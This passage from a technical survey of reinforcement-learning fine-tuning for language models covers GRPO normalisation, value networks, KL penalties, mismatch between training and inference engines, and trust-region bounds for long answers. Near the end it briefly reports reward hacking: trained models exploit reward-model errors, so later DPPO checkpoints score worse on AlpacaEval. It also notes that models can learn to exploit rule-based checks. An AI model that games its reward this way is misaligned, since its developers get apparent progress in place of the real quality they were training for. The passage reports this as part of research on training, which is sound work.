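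Correcting the biases seems to do little for accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed one normalisation at a time when training a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Dr. GRPO scored 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for a single standard run. The gap is about as large as the variation between runs. By early 2026, most reinforcement learning libraries nevertheless averaged over tokens, according to *PrAg-PO* (2026).

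### The case against the value network

The value network is usually about as large as the policy, and *DeepSeekMath* gives the memory and computation it requires as one reason for dropping it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports that the value network and its optimiser take up 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. *DeepSeekMath* adds that accurate values for every token may be hard to learn when only the last token is scored.

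Ahmadian and colleagues argue that fine-tuning does not need a value network, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens and its gradients are less noisy than those of a randomly initialised robot controller. In their tests, PPO earned the most reward at $\lambda = 1$ and less each time $\lambda$ was reduced. At $\lambda = 1$, errors in the value network add noise to the gradient but do not bias it before clipping takes effect, so a baseline that takes less compute can replace the network. Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on summaries and dialogue. The figures are the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from the dataset.

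| Method | One action is | Summaries | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | a token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with value network | a token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, average past reward as baseline | an answer | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | an answer | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The two middle rows are close, so treating whole answers as single actions did not worsen the results here. The comparison with PPO is less convincing because, with the Llama model, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO. This suggests that PPO had gone wrong in a way that better settings might have prevented.

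Ahmadian and colleagues also switched off clipping, and the reward did not fall. Clipping had affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average. In *DeepSeekMath* it could have had no effect, because the trainers took only one gradient step per batch. All importance ratios equal 1 when that step is taken, so only the learning rate limited the distance from the old policy.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether value networks are as accurate at each state as the theorems assume. They ran 256 continuations from each step of a mathematical solution to obtain nearly exact values. The network looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in returns. But when used to rank five possible next steps, it placed the best one first barely more often than chance for most of the training. This is probably because prompts differ greatly in difficulty, so a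 network can explain most of the variance by predicting how hard each problem is, even if it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

Some recent methods still use value networks. *TPPO* (2026) proposes a new kind and lists several other attempts to make them work for long reasoning, including VAPO (2025) and HL-Gauss PPO (2026).

### Restarting from any prefix

Resets offer another way to estimate per-state values in text. Kakade and Langford's restart distribution and TRPO's vine estimator both require resets, which are easy with a language model because it can resume from any prefix the program feeds back in.

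VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al.) uses this to replace the value network. It splits each sampled solution into reasoning steps, generates $K$ continuations from the start of each step, and averages their scores to estimate the value of that prefix. A step's advantage is the change in value from its beginning to its end. In the station example with $K = 9$, the standard error is about 0.13 for the estimated value of the prefix "right" and about 0.09 for that of the prompt. The estimated advantage of opening with "right" is the difference between the two, so its standard error is about 0.16. PPO's estimate from one answer has a standard error of 0.4, even with a perfect value network.

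VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on two sets of mathematics problems with both models tested. Each of its updates took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one, but it needed fewer updates to reach PPO's best accuracy.

| Model | Fewer gradient steps than PPO | Less time than PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RhoMath, 1.1 billion parameters | 9 times | 3.0 times |
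| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion parameters | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |

Like TRPO's vines, these continuations improve the advantage estimates but not the coverage. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) addresses coverage with a method called DR-PO, which starts each training answer partway through an answer from a dataset and lets the policy finish it. A station model that always opens with "left" could then learn what to do after "right" if the dataset included the answer "right left".

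Their theorem bounds how far the trained policy falls short of a chosen comparison policy, measured by the true reward. Leaving out the optimisation error, the bound is

$$\left(\sqrt{C_{\text{answer}}} + \sqrt{C_{\text{near}}}\right)\varepsilon_{\text{reward}} + 2H\sqrt{C_{\text{prefix}}}\;\varepsilon_{\text{value}},$$

where $H$ is the number of tokens and the two $\varepsilon$ terms are the errors of the reward model and the value estimates. $C_{\text{answer}}$ and $C_{\text{prefix}}$ are the largest ratios between the comparison policy's probabilities and the reference policy's, for whole answers and for single steps. $C_{\text{near}}$ is the largest such ratio for any policy within a certain KL divergence of the reference. This is Kakade and Langford's coverage condition again, joined by a term for the learned reward.

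These constants can be very large. If the comparison policy makes each of 50 tokens 1.2 times as likely as the reference does, $C_{\text{answer}}$ is about 9,000. Chang and colleagues note that $C_{\text{near}}$ is finite whenever the KL divergence is, but it can still be large. The garbled answer from the discussion of learned rewards had a ratio of 100,000 at a divergence of only 0.01. The theorem applies to a mirror-descent update with prefixes from the reference policy, whereas the summarisation experiments used PPO's update and prefixes from human-written summaries. Chang and colleagues describe PPO as a heuristic approximation of the update they analysed.

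In those experiments GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's summaries to human-written ones 70.2 per cent of the time, compared with 62.3 per cent for PPO, at almost the same KL divergence from the reference (16.8 and 16.3). DR-PO's preference rate was 60.7 per cent when no answers started from a dataset prefix, 66.5 per cent when half did and 68.5 per cent when all did, though each figure comes from one run. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DR-PO scored 12.0 per cent and PPO 8.5 per cent.

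Despite these results, most published training recipes generate complete answers from the prompt. The extra computation is probably one reason. Kazemnejad and colleagues limited solutions to 1,024 tokens. If a solution has ten steps, generating nine continuations from each step produces about as much extra text as 45 full solutions. With a hundred steps, it produces as much as about 450. Using fewer restart points would reduce the extra text but give coarser advantages. DR-PO doesn't require this extra text, but it needs a collection of good answers, and many reasoning datasets contain only each problem's final result.

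### The reference penalty moves into the loss

The recipe of 2019 to 2022 subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, and RLOO still does. GRPO instead adds it to the loss, which *DeepSeekMath* justifies as a way to keep the advantage calculation simple. For each token it uses the estimate

$$\rho - \ln \rho - 1, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi},$$

which is never negative and whose average over the policy's own tokens is the KL divergence from the policy to the reference.

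An estimate of the KL divergence can be right on average and still have the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that differentiating such an estimate as a loss usually fails to give the gradient of the divergence, and that several open-source programs differentiate it this way. The divergence is an average over the policy's own samples, so changing the policy changes which samples appear. Differentiating the estimate on fixed samples leaves out this effect.

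The earlier example with three answers shows the consequences. For each method, the table gives the weight that pushes a sampled answer's log-probability up or down to reduce the penalty.

| Answer | Reference | Policy | Correct weight | Log ratio as loss | GRPO's estimate as loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.5 | 0.1 | +1.61 | −1 | +4.00 |
| second | 0.3 | 0.1 | +1.10 | −1 | +2.00 |
| third | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.39 | −1 | −0.75 |

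The simplest estimate of the penalty, the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, gives every answer equal weight in the gradient when added to the loss. These contributions cancel on average, so the penalty only adds noise. Subtracting the same logarithm from the reward instead gives the correct weights.

GRPO's estimate pushes the policy in sensible directions but with the wrong strength. Its average gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the divergence in the opposite order. This strongly discourages dropping answers that the reference policy gives, which helps to preserve coverage. But when an answer has become too common, the weight pushing its probability back down never exceeds 1. For the garbled answer, whose probability rose from one in 100 million to one in 1,000, the correct weight is 11.5. GRPO's penalty is therefore weak against the kind of over-optimisation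 that originally motivated a reference penalty.

### Removing the penalty

*DeepSeekMath* used a penalty weight of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a weight of 0.001 for R1-Zero, and its developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which made 26 references over 10,400 steps. Even if the reference had stayed fixed, with that weight and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the best policy would give wrong answers at most a thousandth of the probability. The penalty therefore could not hold the final model near the initial one.

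DAPO removed the penalty altogether, as did Liu and colleagues. They argue that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based check of the final answer doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes. Removing the penalty also saves memory and computation because the reference model is no longer needed. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *AgentMath* (2025) omit the penalty to encourage exploration, and *UloRL* (2025), a method for very long answers, follows DAPO in omitting it.

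The argument about accuracy holds only if the check measures what the trainer wants, and models can learn to exploit such checks. The penalty also had other purposes, such as keeping text varied and fluent, which a correct grader does not ensure. Ahmadian and colleagues, who worked with learned rewards, call the penalty crucial because answers become less coherent without it.

There is also some evidence that a small penalty stabilises training when a rule grades the answers. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried several penalty weights on mathematics problems. For PPO they chose 0.0001, the smallest they tried, which suggests that PPO hardly needed the penalty. GRPO and RLOO needed further tuning to keep training stable, and for these they chose a weight thirty times as large, although 0.0001 was also an option.

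The improvement theorems never relied on the reference penalty, and removing it simplifies their setting because the objective is again an ordinary expected reward.

Practice in 2026 is divided over the KL penalty. *PrAg-PO* keeps the KL term in its objective, and *Sparse but Critical* (2026) still describes an explicit KL penalty as typical of GRPO but not of DAPO. In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert writes that KL penalties have become less common and that people often switch them off when training reasoning models.

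## 2025–2026: when the samples do not come from the old policy

The improvement bounds assume that the old policy generated the data. Large training systems break this assumption in two ways. They generate answers with one program and compute updates with another, and the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token even with the same weights. Many systems also train on answers from weights that are several updates old. In 2025, several groups traced sudden collapses in training to these differences.

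### Two roles for one policy

The old policy has two roles in TRPO and PPO. It supplies the samples, so its probabilities belong in the denominator of the importance ratio. It is also the anchor from which the method measures the size of a step. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, pointed out that these can be two different policies. If $\pi_{\text{roll}}$ is the rollout policy, $\pi_{\text{anchor}}$ the anchor and $\pi$ the policy being updated, their version of PPO's clipped objective is

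$$\frac{\pi_{\text{anchor}}}{\pi_{\text{roll}}}\, \min\big(rA,\; \mathrm{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad r = \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}}.$$

The first factor corrects for the source of the sample. The clipping limits movement from the anchor, which can be any recent policy.

They tested this on 16 video games by delaying the data by a fixed number of iterations, each of 65,536 game steps. When a recent policy was used for both roles, even a short delay made training highly unstable because the ratios had the wrong denominator. When the rollout policy was used for both, short delays slowed learning unnecessarily, although the more cautious updates helped when the data was very old. With separate policies, performance hardly fell until the delay reached about eight iterations.

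Hilton and colleagues conclude that the anchor's age matters and that it does not matter whether the anchor generated the data. For the improvement theorems, the source of the data does matter, because token ratios do not correct the distribution of states. Suppose the station model now opens with "right" 80 per cent of the time and with each other word 10 per cent of the time. It still follows "right" with "left" 80 per cent of the time, and its expected score is 0.69. But the data come from the original policy, which opened with "right" 20 per cent of the time. An update makes the opening "right" one percentage point more likely at the expense of "left", and makes "left" one point less likely after "right".

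With exact advantages and ratios, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.003 − 0.002 = 0.001. The true score falls by about 0.005. Halving the step roughly halves both numbers, so no step in this direction helps, however short. With stale data, part of the error shrinks only in proportion to the step, as the predicted gain does, and not with its square. (Some newer methods, such as that of Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, measure the step from the rollout policy instead.)

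### Three sources of mismatch

Generating text is slow. It took about 70 per cent of training time for one model with 32 billion parameters, according to *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (2026), a lecture by Feng Yao and colleagues. Developers therefore generate answers with fast inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang, and compute gradients with training engines such as FSDP and Megatron. The engines implement the same mathematics with different kernels, the low-level routines that run on the processor. Different kernels may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the result because computers round after each operation. An inference engine may also switch kernels when the number of answers in a batch changes.

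Mixture-of-experts models amplify these small differences. In each layer, a router scores many small networks, called experts, and activates only the few that score highest. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one runs. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by generating answers to 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang and running the same text through Megatron. About 10 per cent of the routers chose different experts, and 94 per cent of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

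The KL divergence between the two engines was about 0.0015 per token for this model, compared with 0.00064 for a model without experts. Both figures are far below the 0.01 that TRPO usually allowed per decision. Over a 10,000-token answer, however, these averages would add up to about 15 and 6.4 before the first update.

The third source is asynchronous training. A synchronous system waits for the longest answer in a batch, while an asynchronous one keeps generating as the trainer updates the weights. *Relax* (2026) credits AReaL, an asynchronous system from 2025, with speeding up training by as much as 2.77 times. The drawback is staleness, which *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides into the lag that builds up while the model writes an answer and the lag that builds up while the finished answer waits in a pool. The weights may also change partway through an answer.

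Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, separate the sources by writing each token's ratio as a product:

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{roll}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{roll}}} \times \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the training engine computes with the weights that generated the sample. For example, the inference engine might give a token a probability of 0.20, while the training engine gives it 0.25 with the same weights and 0.30 with the latest ones. The ratio of the latest training probability to the inference probability is then 0.30/0.20 = 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5. The first factor measures the disagreement between engines, and the second measures staleness. In a mixture-of-experts model, routing the token to different experts can change both factors.

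### The collapses of 2025

In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues warned that training assumed to be on-policy was actually off-policy. With identical weights for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, vLLM gave some tokens a probability of 1 while FSDP gave them a probability of 0. They changed vLLM to report the probabilities it actually sampled from and to compute its last layer more precisely, which reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

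A month later, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance described four failed runs in *When Speed Kills Stability*. The runs trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO to use tools over several turns, with 1,024 answers per batch. Some took one gradient step per batch and others took four. In every run the gradients suddenly exploded, and the usual fixes did not help. Staleness could not explain the failures in the runs with one step per batch, so they suspected the mismatch between the engines. This inference was reasonable, but they had no run without the mismatch for comparison.

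*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared training with the inference engine vLLM to training with VeXact, an engine the researchers built so that its probabilities match the training engine's to the last bit. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, taking one gradient step per batch. With vLLM, the model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280, while with VeXact it kept rising and reached 0.534.

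They also trained a smaller model with GRPO, using the training engine's probabilities in the denominator. Training reward dropped from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps. The measured KL divergence from the old policy stayed close to that of the stable VeXact run, so monitoring this trust-region measure alone would not have revealed the problem.

Small errors can accumulate through a term that Marek and Ryabinin call drift. Suppose an answer is already correct and either of two synonyms could come next, both with an estimated advantage of +0.5. The training engine gives each a probability of 0.50, but the inference engine samples the first one 51 per cent of the time. The average update then favours the first synonym, although neither is better. The inference engine also uses the updated weights, so it samples that word even more often, and the next update favours it again. An accurate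 value network would largely prevent this, because the average advantage at each prefix would be close to zero. GRPO instead uses the average reward for the whole prompt as its baseline, so advantages are positive at prefixes of good answers and negative at prefixes of bad ones.

### Truncated weights

Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling, which works as follows:

1. The inference engine records the probability of each token it writes.
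2. Before the first gradient step, the training engine calculates the same token's probability with the same weights.
3. The program divides the second number by the first, caps the result at a constant such as 2 or 3, and multiplies the token's PPO term by it.

Without the cap, a few tokens to which the engines assign very different probabilities dominate the gradient. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derived a bound on the gradient's mean squared error in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. For a trained mixture-of-experts model, the bound was more than twenty times as large with exact weights as with no correction.

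Zheng and colleagues show that even exact token weights only approximate the weight of a whole answer. The true weight is the product of the token ratios, while the approximation is 1 plus the sum of their deviations from 1. If every ratio is 1.001, the approximation gives 1.100 for 100 tokens, close to the true 1.105. For 5,000 tokens it gives 6, but the true weight is 148. Whole-answer weights avoid this error but are very noisy.

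*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model initially solved 20 to 80 per cent of the time. A sound algorithm should be able to reach almost 100 per cent on these problems. Where the table shows two figures, they come from two training libraries.

| Method | Number format | Best training accuracy | Collapsed later |
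|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no correction | BF16 | 73% and 84% | yes |
| GRPO, truncated token weights | BF16 | 82% and 88% | yes |
| GRPO, whole-answer weights, discarding answers with a ratio above 3 | BF16 | 95% | no |
| Policy gradient, whole-answer weights | FP16 | 99% | no |

Truncated token weights therefore delayed the collapse without preventing it. They may work better when badly mismatched answers are also rejected, a combination that came close to the exact run in the VeXact experiments. Yu and colleagues cap the difference in odds instead of the ratio of the two engines' probabilities, because a fixed cap on the ratio affects mainly uncertain tokens. If the training engine's odds for a token are twice the inference engine's, the ratio is 1.9 when the training engine gives the token a probability of 0.1, but only 1.01 when it gives 0.99. Capping the difference in odds gave the best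 average on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested.

All these weights reduce the harm from the mismatch, but the samples still do not come from the old policy. The weights also leave what Qi and colleagues call the deployment gap, because they correct the gradient for the training engine's policy while users receive answers from an inference engine. The VeXact researchers found that, after updates to a small model, 17.3 per cent of token probabilities had moved in the wrong direction for their advantage, compared with none when the engines matched. In *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) accordingly argue that monotonic improvement should mean improvement of the inference policy.

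### Matched precision

The last row of the table uses a different number format. BF16, the standard for training language models, and FP16 both store a number in 16 bits. FP16 uses more of those bits for precision and fewer for range, so the next number after 1 is about 1.0010, compared with 1.0078 in BF16. Qi and colleagues used FP16 in both engines, which made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. The differences between algorithms then almost disappeared.

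FP16 makes the assumption nearly true, but it cannot represent numbers above about 66,000, which Qi and colleagues say may cause difficulties in extremely large models. They also tried training in BF16 and generating in 32-bit precision, which was stable, but generation took almost three times as long.

VeXact goes further and restores the assumption exactly, as long as the samples are fresh. Both engines run the same model code, with kernels that add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size, which makes them somewhat slower. Many developers are instead moving towards 8-bit generation, which is faster but increases the mismatch. *FP8-RL* (2026) provides software for this. Yao reported in a lecture that, with truncated weights, 8-bit generation matched 16-bit generation on the 32-billion-parameter model, so some teams may accept the larger mismatch.

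### Replaying the experts

Ma and colleagues address the routing problem by making the training engine use the same experts as the inference engine, which records its choices for every token in every layer. The training engine still calculates each expert's weight itself, so the router continues to learn. This replay halved the KL divergence between the engines, from 0.0015 to 0.00075 per token, and made large disagreements one-tenth as frequent. It slowed training by 3.45 per cent. The remaining divergence is close to that of a model without experts, so replay removes most of the divergence added by routing but not the ordinary rounding differences.

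Replay also changes the policy that the trainer optimises. Zheng and colleagues point out that the gradient is computed for a model that must use the recorded experts, whereas the deployed model chooses its own. *PR2* (2026) adds that recorded choices go out of date as the router learns, and that replay is stable only while the old and new choices remain close.

Zheng and colleagues ran experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They found that with one gradient step per batch, a basic policy gradient with importance weights was the most stable method and replay was unnecessary. With several steps per batch, training needed both clipping and replay.

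### Stale samples

Better arithmetic does not reduce staleness. Li, Zhou and Lan tested the two problems separately in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on number puzzles for 40 steps, either with an 8-bit inference engine or with one that kept its initial weights throughout. Score centering, one of the corrections, removes drift by subtracting the average gradient over the inference engine's next-token probabilities.

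| Correction | Test accuracy, 8-bit engine | Test accuracy, stale engine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO, anchored to the latest policy | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Truncated weights and score centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training without either problem reached 46.5 per cent, so the best corrections almost eliminated the harm from 8-bit generation but not from staleness. PPO's failure with the stale engine matches what Hilton and colleagues saw when they put a recent policy in the denominator.

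Li and colleagues attribute the difference to a feedback loop. The numerical error stayed about the same size during their runs, whereas staleness grows with every update, and the bias it causes feeds into the next one. Importance weights interrupt this loop only while they remain similar in size. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, they stopped working at step 11, when their effective sample size (the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative) fell below half the actual number. Copying the latest model parameters to the inference engine at that point prevented collapses. This temporarily restores fresh sampling but sacrifices some of the speed that asynchronous training was meant to provide.

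Forty steps may be too few to show how numerical errors develop. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that the mismatch depends on how training has changed the weights, and that smaller updates suppress it. Qi and colleagues saw the mismatch grow before each collapse. Other methods adjust the step limit to the age of the data. *Stale but Stable* (2026) tightens clipping for the tokens whose ratios suggest the most staleness. This also reduces the damage, but it does not change which policy produced the samples.

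### What developers use

Developers of released models have adopted several of these remedies. According to Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, DeepSeek discards answers based on the geometric mean of their token ratios when training DeepSeek-V3.2, and the coding company Cognition masks whole answers when training SWE-grep. Yu and colleagues describe how the Ling team, which develops open mixture-of-experts models, discards individual tokens on which the engines disagree too much. DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026, uses kernels whose results do not depend on batch size, and the VeXact researchers cite it as evidence that such kernels can be fast enough for large-scale training.

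The separation that Hilton and colleagues introduced is now part of standard software. The open-source library verl keeps the rollout, anchor and current policies separate, and accepts samples from other engines or old checkpoints. A survey on a personal blog, *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, reports that nearly all leading developers of open-weight models now train asynchronously, each with its own fixes. It also reports that none of these fixes is robust when the samples are very old.

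## 2025–2026: trust-region bounds for long answers

Even if the old policy generates every sample, TRPO's theorem guarantees nothing for text, because its penalty is infinite without discounting. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, keep the theorem by assuming a discount factor below 1. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, instead derive a bound that depends on the number of tokens. (SEARN's bound of 2009 also counted decisions, but it covered only policy mixtures.)

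### Counting tokens instead of discounting

Let $R$ be the score of an answer, between $-\xi$ and $\xi$. Let $T$ be the largest number of tokens and $\rho_t$ the importance ratio of token $t$. The new policy's probability of an answer is the old probability times the product of the token ratios, so the true gain in expected reward is

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \eta(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[R\,\Big(\prod_t \rho_t - 1\Big)\Big], \qquad \prod_t \rho_t - 1 = \sum_t (\rho_t - 1) \prod_{j>t} \rho_j.$$

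For two tokens, the second formula reads $\rho_1\rho_2 - 1 = (\rho_1 - 1)\rho_2 + (\rho_2 - 1)$. The surrogate objective $L$ sets every product of later ratios to 1. This amounts to changing one token at a time and letting the old policy finish the answer. The surrogate therefore differs from the true gain by

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[R \sum_t (\rho_t - 1)\Big(1 - \prod_{j>t}\rho_j\Big)\Big].$$

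Let $D$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions after any prefix. The bound then takes three steps:

1. The average size of $\rho_t - 1$ is twice the total variation distance at that prefix, so it is at most $2D$.
2. The average size of the last factor is twice the distance between the two policies' continuations after token $t$. Each of the $T-t$ remaining tokens adds at most $D$ to that distance, so the factor averages at most $2(T-t)D$.
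3. Multiplying the two limits and adding over all tokens gives

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \eta(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - 2\xi\, T(T-1)\, D^2.$$

In the station example, a step that covers a fraction $m$ of the full update has a penalty of $1.44m^2$. That is slightly looser than the $1.15m^2$ from TRPO's theorem and about five times the true error.

The surrogate's actual error, like the bound on it, can grow with the square of the answer's length. Suppose the old policy almost never slips, while the new one slips with probability 0.0001 at each token. One slip is harmless, but a second turns a score of 1 into 0. The surrogate predicts no change because it includes only the effect of one departure at a time. For 1,000 tokens, the expected score actually falls by about 0.005, and the bound allows a fall of 0.02. Doubling the length nearly quadruples both.

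Qi and colleagues add a second bound, which they recommend for long answers. Its penalty is $4\xi\bar{D}$, where $\bar{D}$ is the total variation distance added up over the tokens of an answer and averaged over the old policy's answers. This bound can never certify an improvement, because the surrogate is at most $2\xi\bar{D}$ by the first step above, and subtracting the penalty leaves at most zero.

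### The bound at 4,096 tokens

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, work out the first bound for an answer of 4,096 tokens with a reward between 0 and 1. They assume that the KL divergence after any prefix is at most 0.0001, a hundredth of the average that TRPO usually allowed. By Pinsker's inequality $D^2$ is then at most 0.00005, and the surrogate's error could be as large as

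$$4096 \times 4095 \times 0.0001 \approx 1677.$$

Much of this excess arises because the proof measures the change in prefixes by adding up total variation token by token. The sum reaches 29 by the last token, although total variation never exceeds 1. Li and colleagues first cap the distance at 1. Their Pinsker-Marginal bound adds up KL divergence instead and converts the total to total variation, so the distance grows only with the square root of the number of tokens and reaches 0.45 at the end. Their Mixed bound uses the divergence between whole answers at every position, which helps if most tokens hardly change.

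The table assumes a whole-answer KL divergence of 0.01. The last column also assumes that total variation is at most 0.005 for any token and 0.05 for whole answers.

| Bound | Growth with length | From KL divergence alone | With total variation known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | $T^2$ | 1,677 | 839 |
| Classical, distance capped at 1 | $T$ for long answers | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Pinsker-Marginal | $T^{3/2}$ | 35.0 | 24.7 |
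| Mixed | $T$ | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The best bound is about 400 times smaller than the classical one, but it is still four times the maximum reward. To guarantee an improvement in that setting, the surrogate would have to predict a gain of more than 4.1, even though a whole-answer total variation of 0.05 limits the change in expected reward to 0.05. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe their guarantees as the first non-vacuous ones for long tasks. In the ICML version of their abstract, they claim only that their method reduces the vacuity of the traditional bounds.

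If all the KL divergences shrink together, and total variation shrinks as their square root, the bounds in the table shrink in proportion to the KL divergences, except the capped classical bound, which shrinks more slowly at first. To keep the error below 1 with the best bound, the largest token divergence must then be at most about 0.00002. If an update should raise the share of correct answers by one percentage point, the error must be below 0.01. The largest token divergence must then be at most about 0.0000002 with the best bound, or 0.0000000006 with the classical one. Ma and colleagues measured an average divergence of 0.00064 per token between two engines running the same ordinary model before any update, which is more than 2,000 times the larger of these two limits.

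### Ratios in a large vocabulary

The bounds limit distances between complete next-token distributions. PPO's clipping tests only the sampled token's ratio, which depends heavily on the token's original probability. Qi and colleagues compare two changes. The KL divergence in the table counts all other tokens as one.

| Change in probability | Ratio | Probability moved | KL divergence | PPO with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 |
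|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.009 | stops further increases |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.18 | allows further decreases |

The second change moves 19 times as much probability, yet clipping allows it. Total variation is half the average of $|\rho - 1|$ over tokens sampled from the old policy, so clipping in effect estimates it from a single token. "Truly Proximal Policy Optimization" warned in 2019 that clipping holds back rare actions. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, nearly every possible next token is rare. Rounding differences between engines make this worse because they distort the ratios of rare tokens most.

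One response is to loosen the limits. DAPO's Clip-Higher raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. This change is modest, since a token that gained the full permitted amount at every update would need 19 updates instead of 26 to get from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01. CISPO, introduced with MiniMax-M1 in 2025, goes much further. It caps each token's importance weight but never discards the token's gradient, so no trust region remains.

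Qi and colleagues tested looser limits on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. They removed clipping only for tokens that the rollout policy had given a probability below 0.1, and the model learned substantially faster than with Clip-Higher alone. Removing just the upper limit for these tokens kept the model's text varied but sped up learning only a little. Removing just the lower limit made early learning much faster, but then the policy lost its variety and the reward dropped. Removing both worked best. The results support looser limits for unlikely tokens, but not Clip-Higher's premise that the upper limit is the main obstacle.

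They also give two lists of the tokens that clipping affects most often. Because many are numbers, mathematical symbols or words such as "Wait" and "Since", they conclude that clipping obstructs reasoning. However, "the" is at or near the top of both lists, so the lists partly reflect which tokens are common.

### Masks based on divergence

Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which keeps PPO's one-sided rule but changes the test. It drops a token's gradient if the update would move that token's probability further from its value under the rollout policy and the distance between the current and rollout policies' next-token distributions already exceeds a threshold. Because storing complete distributions for every token takes too much memory, one version of DPPO uses only the change in the sampled token's probability, and another tracks the 20 most likely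 tokens. The two versions performed similarly.

At a total variation threshold of 0.15, DPPO lets the first change in the table continue and stops the second. At 0.2, the threshold used in most of the DPPO paper's larger experiments, it lets both continue. Like clipping, the single-token version misses changes to tokens that were not sampled.

The stability tests used a model of 1.5 billion parameters and the same 1,460 mathematics problems as the FP16 experiments of 2025. CISPO and a policy gradient with uncapped token weights both collapsed, CISPO sooner. A variant of PPO that measured its steps from the training engine's probabilities also collapsed. DPPO, which measured its steps from the rollout policy, stayed stable and solved nearly all the problems. When the researchers anchored DPPO to the training engine's probabilities instead, it collapsed too. Hilton and colleagues had concluded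 that the anchor need not be the policy that generated the data, but they had studied delayed data rather than differences between engines' probabilities.

A much cruder rule also prevented the collapse. Starting from the uncapped policy gradient, the researchers blocked only updates that would further lower the probability of a token in a below-average answer after it had already fallen by 0.5 or more. The rule blocked at most 0.5 per cent of updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. For an answer of 8,000 tokens, the longest in this test, a distance of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 32 million in the improvement bound. The experiment is good evidence that a few such updates cause collapse, but the rule that blocked them has no connection to guaranteed improvement.

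DPPO also raised a learned reward faster than GRPO did. After 150 steps of fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the reward model's average score was 51.3 with DPPO and 36.7 with GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison of answers that adjusts for length, the win rate rose from 59 per cent before training to 81 per cent with DPPO and 77 per cent with GRPO. A better limit on each step makes training more effective at raising the reward, including by exploiting the reward model's errors. By step 450 DPPO's score had reached 70.3, but its later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

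Like clipping, DPPO's mask does not pull a token back once it has moved too far. Yao and colleagues replace the mask with a smooth penalty. If an update moves a token's probability away from the rollout policy, the penalty multiplies the gradient by

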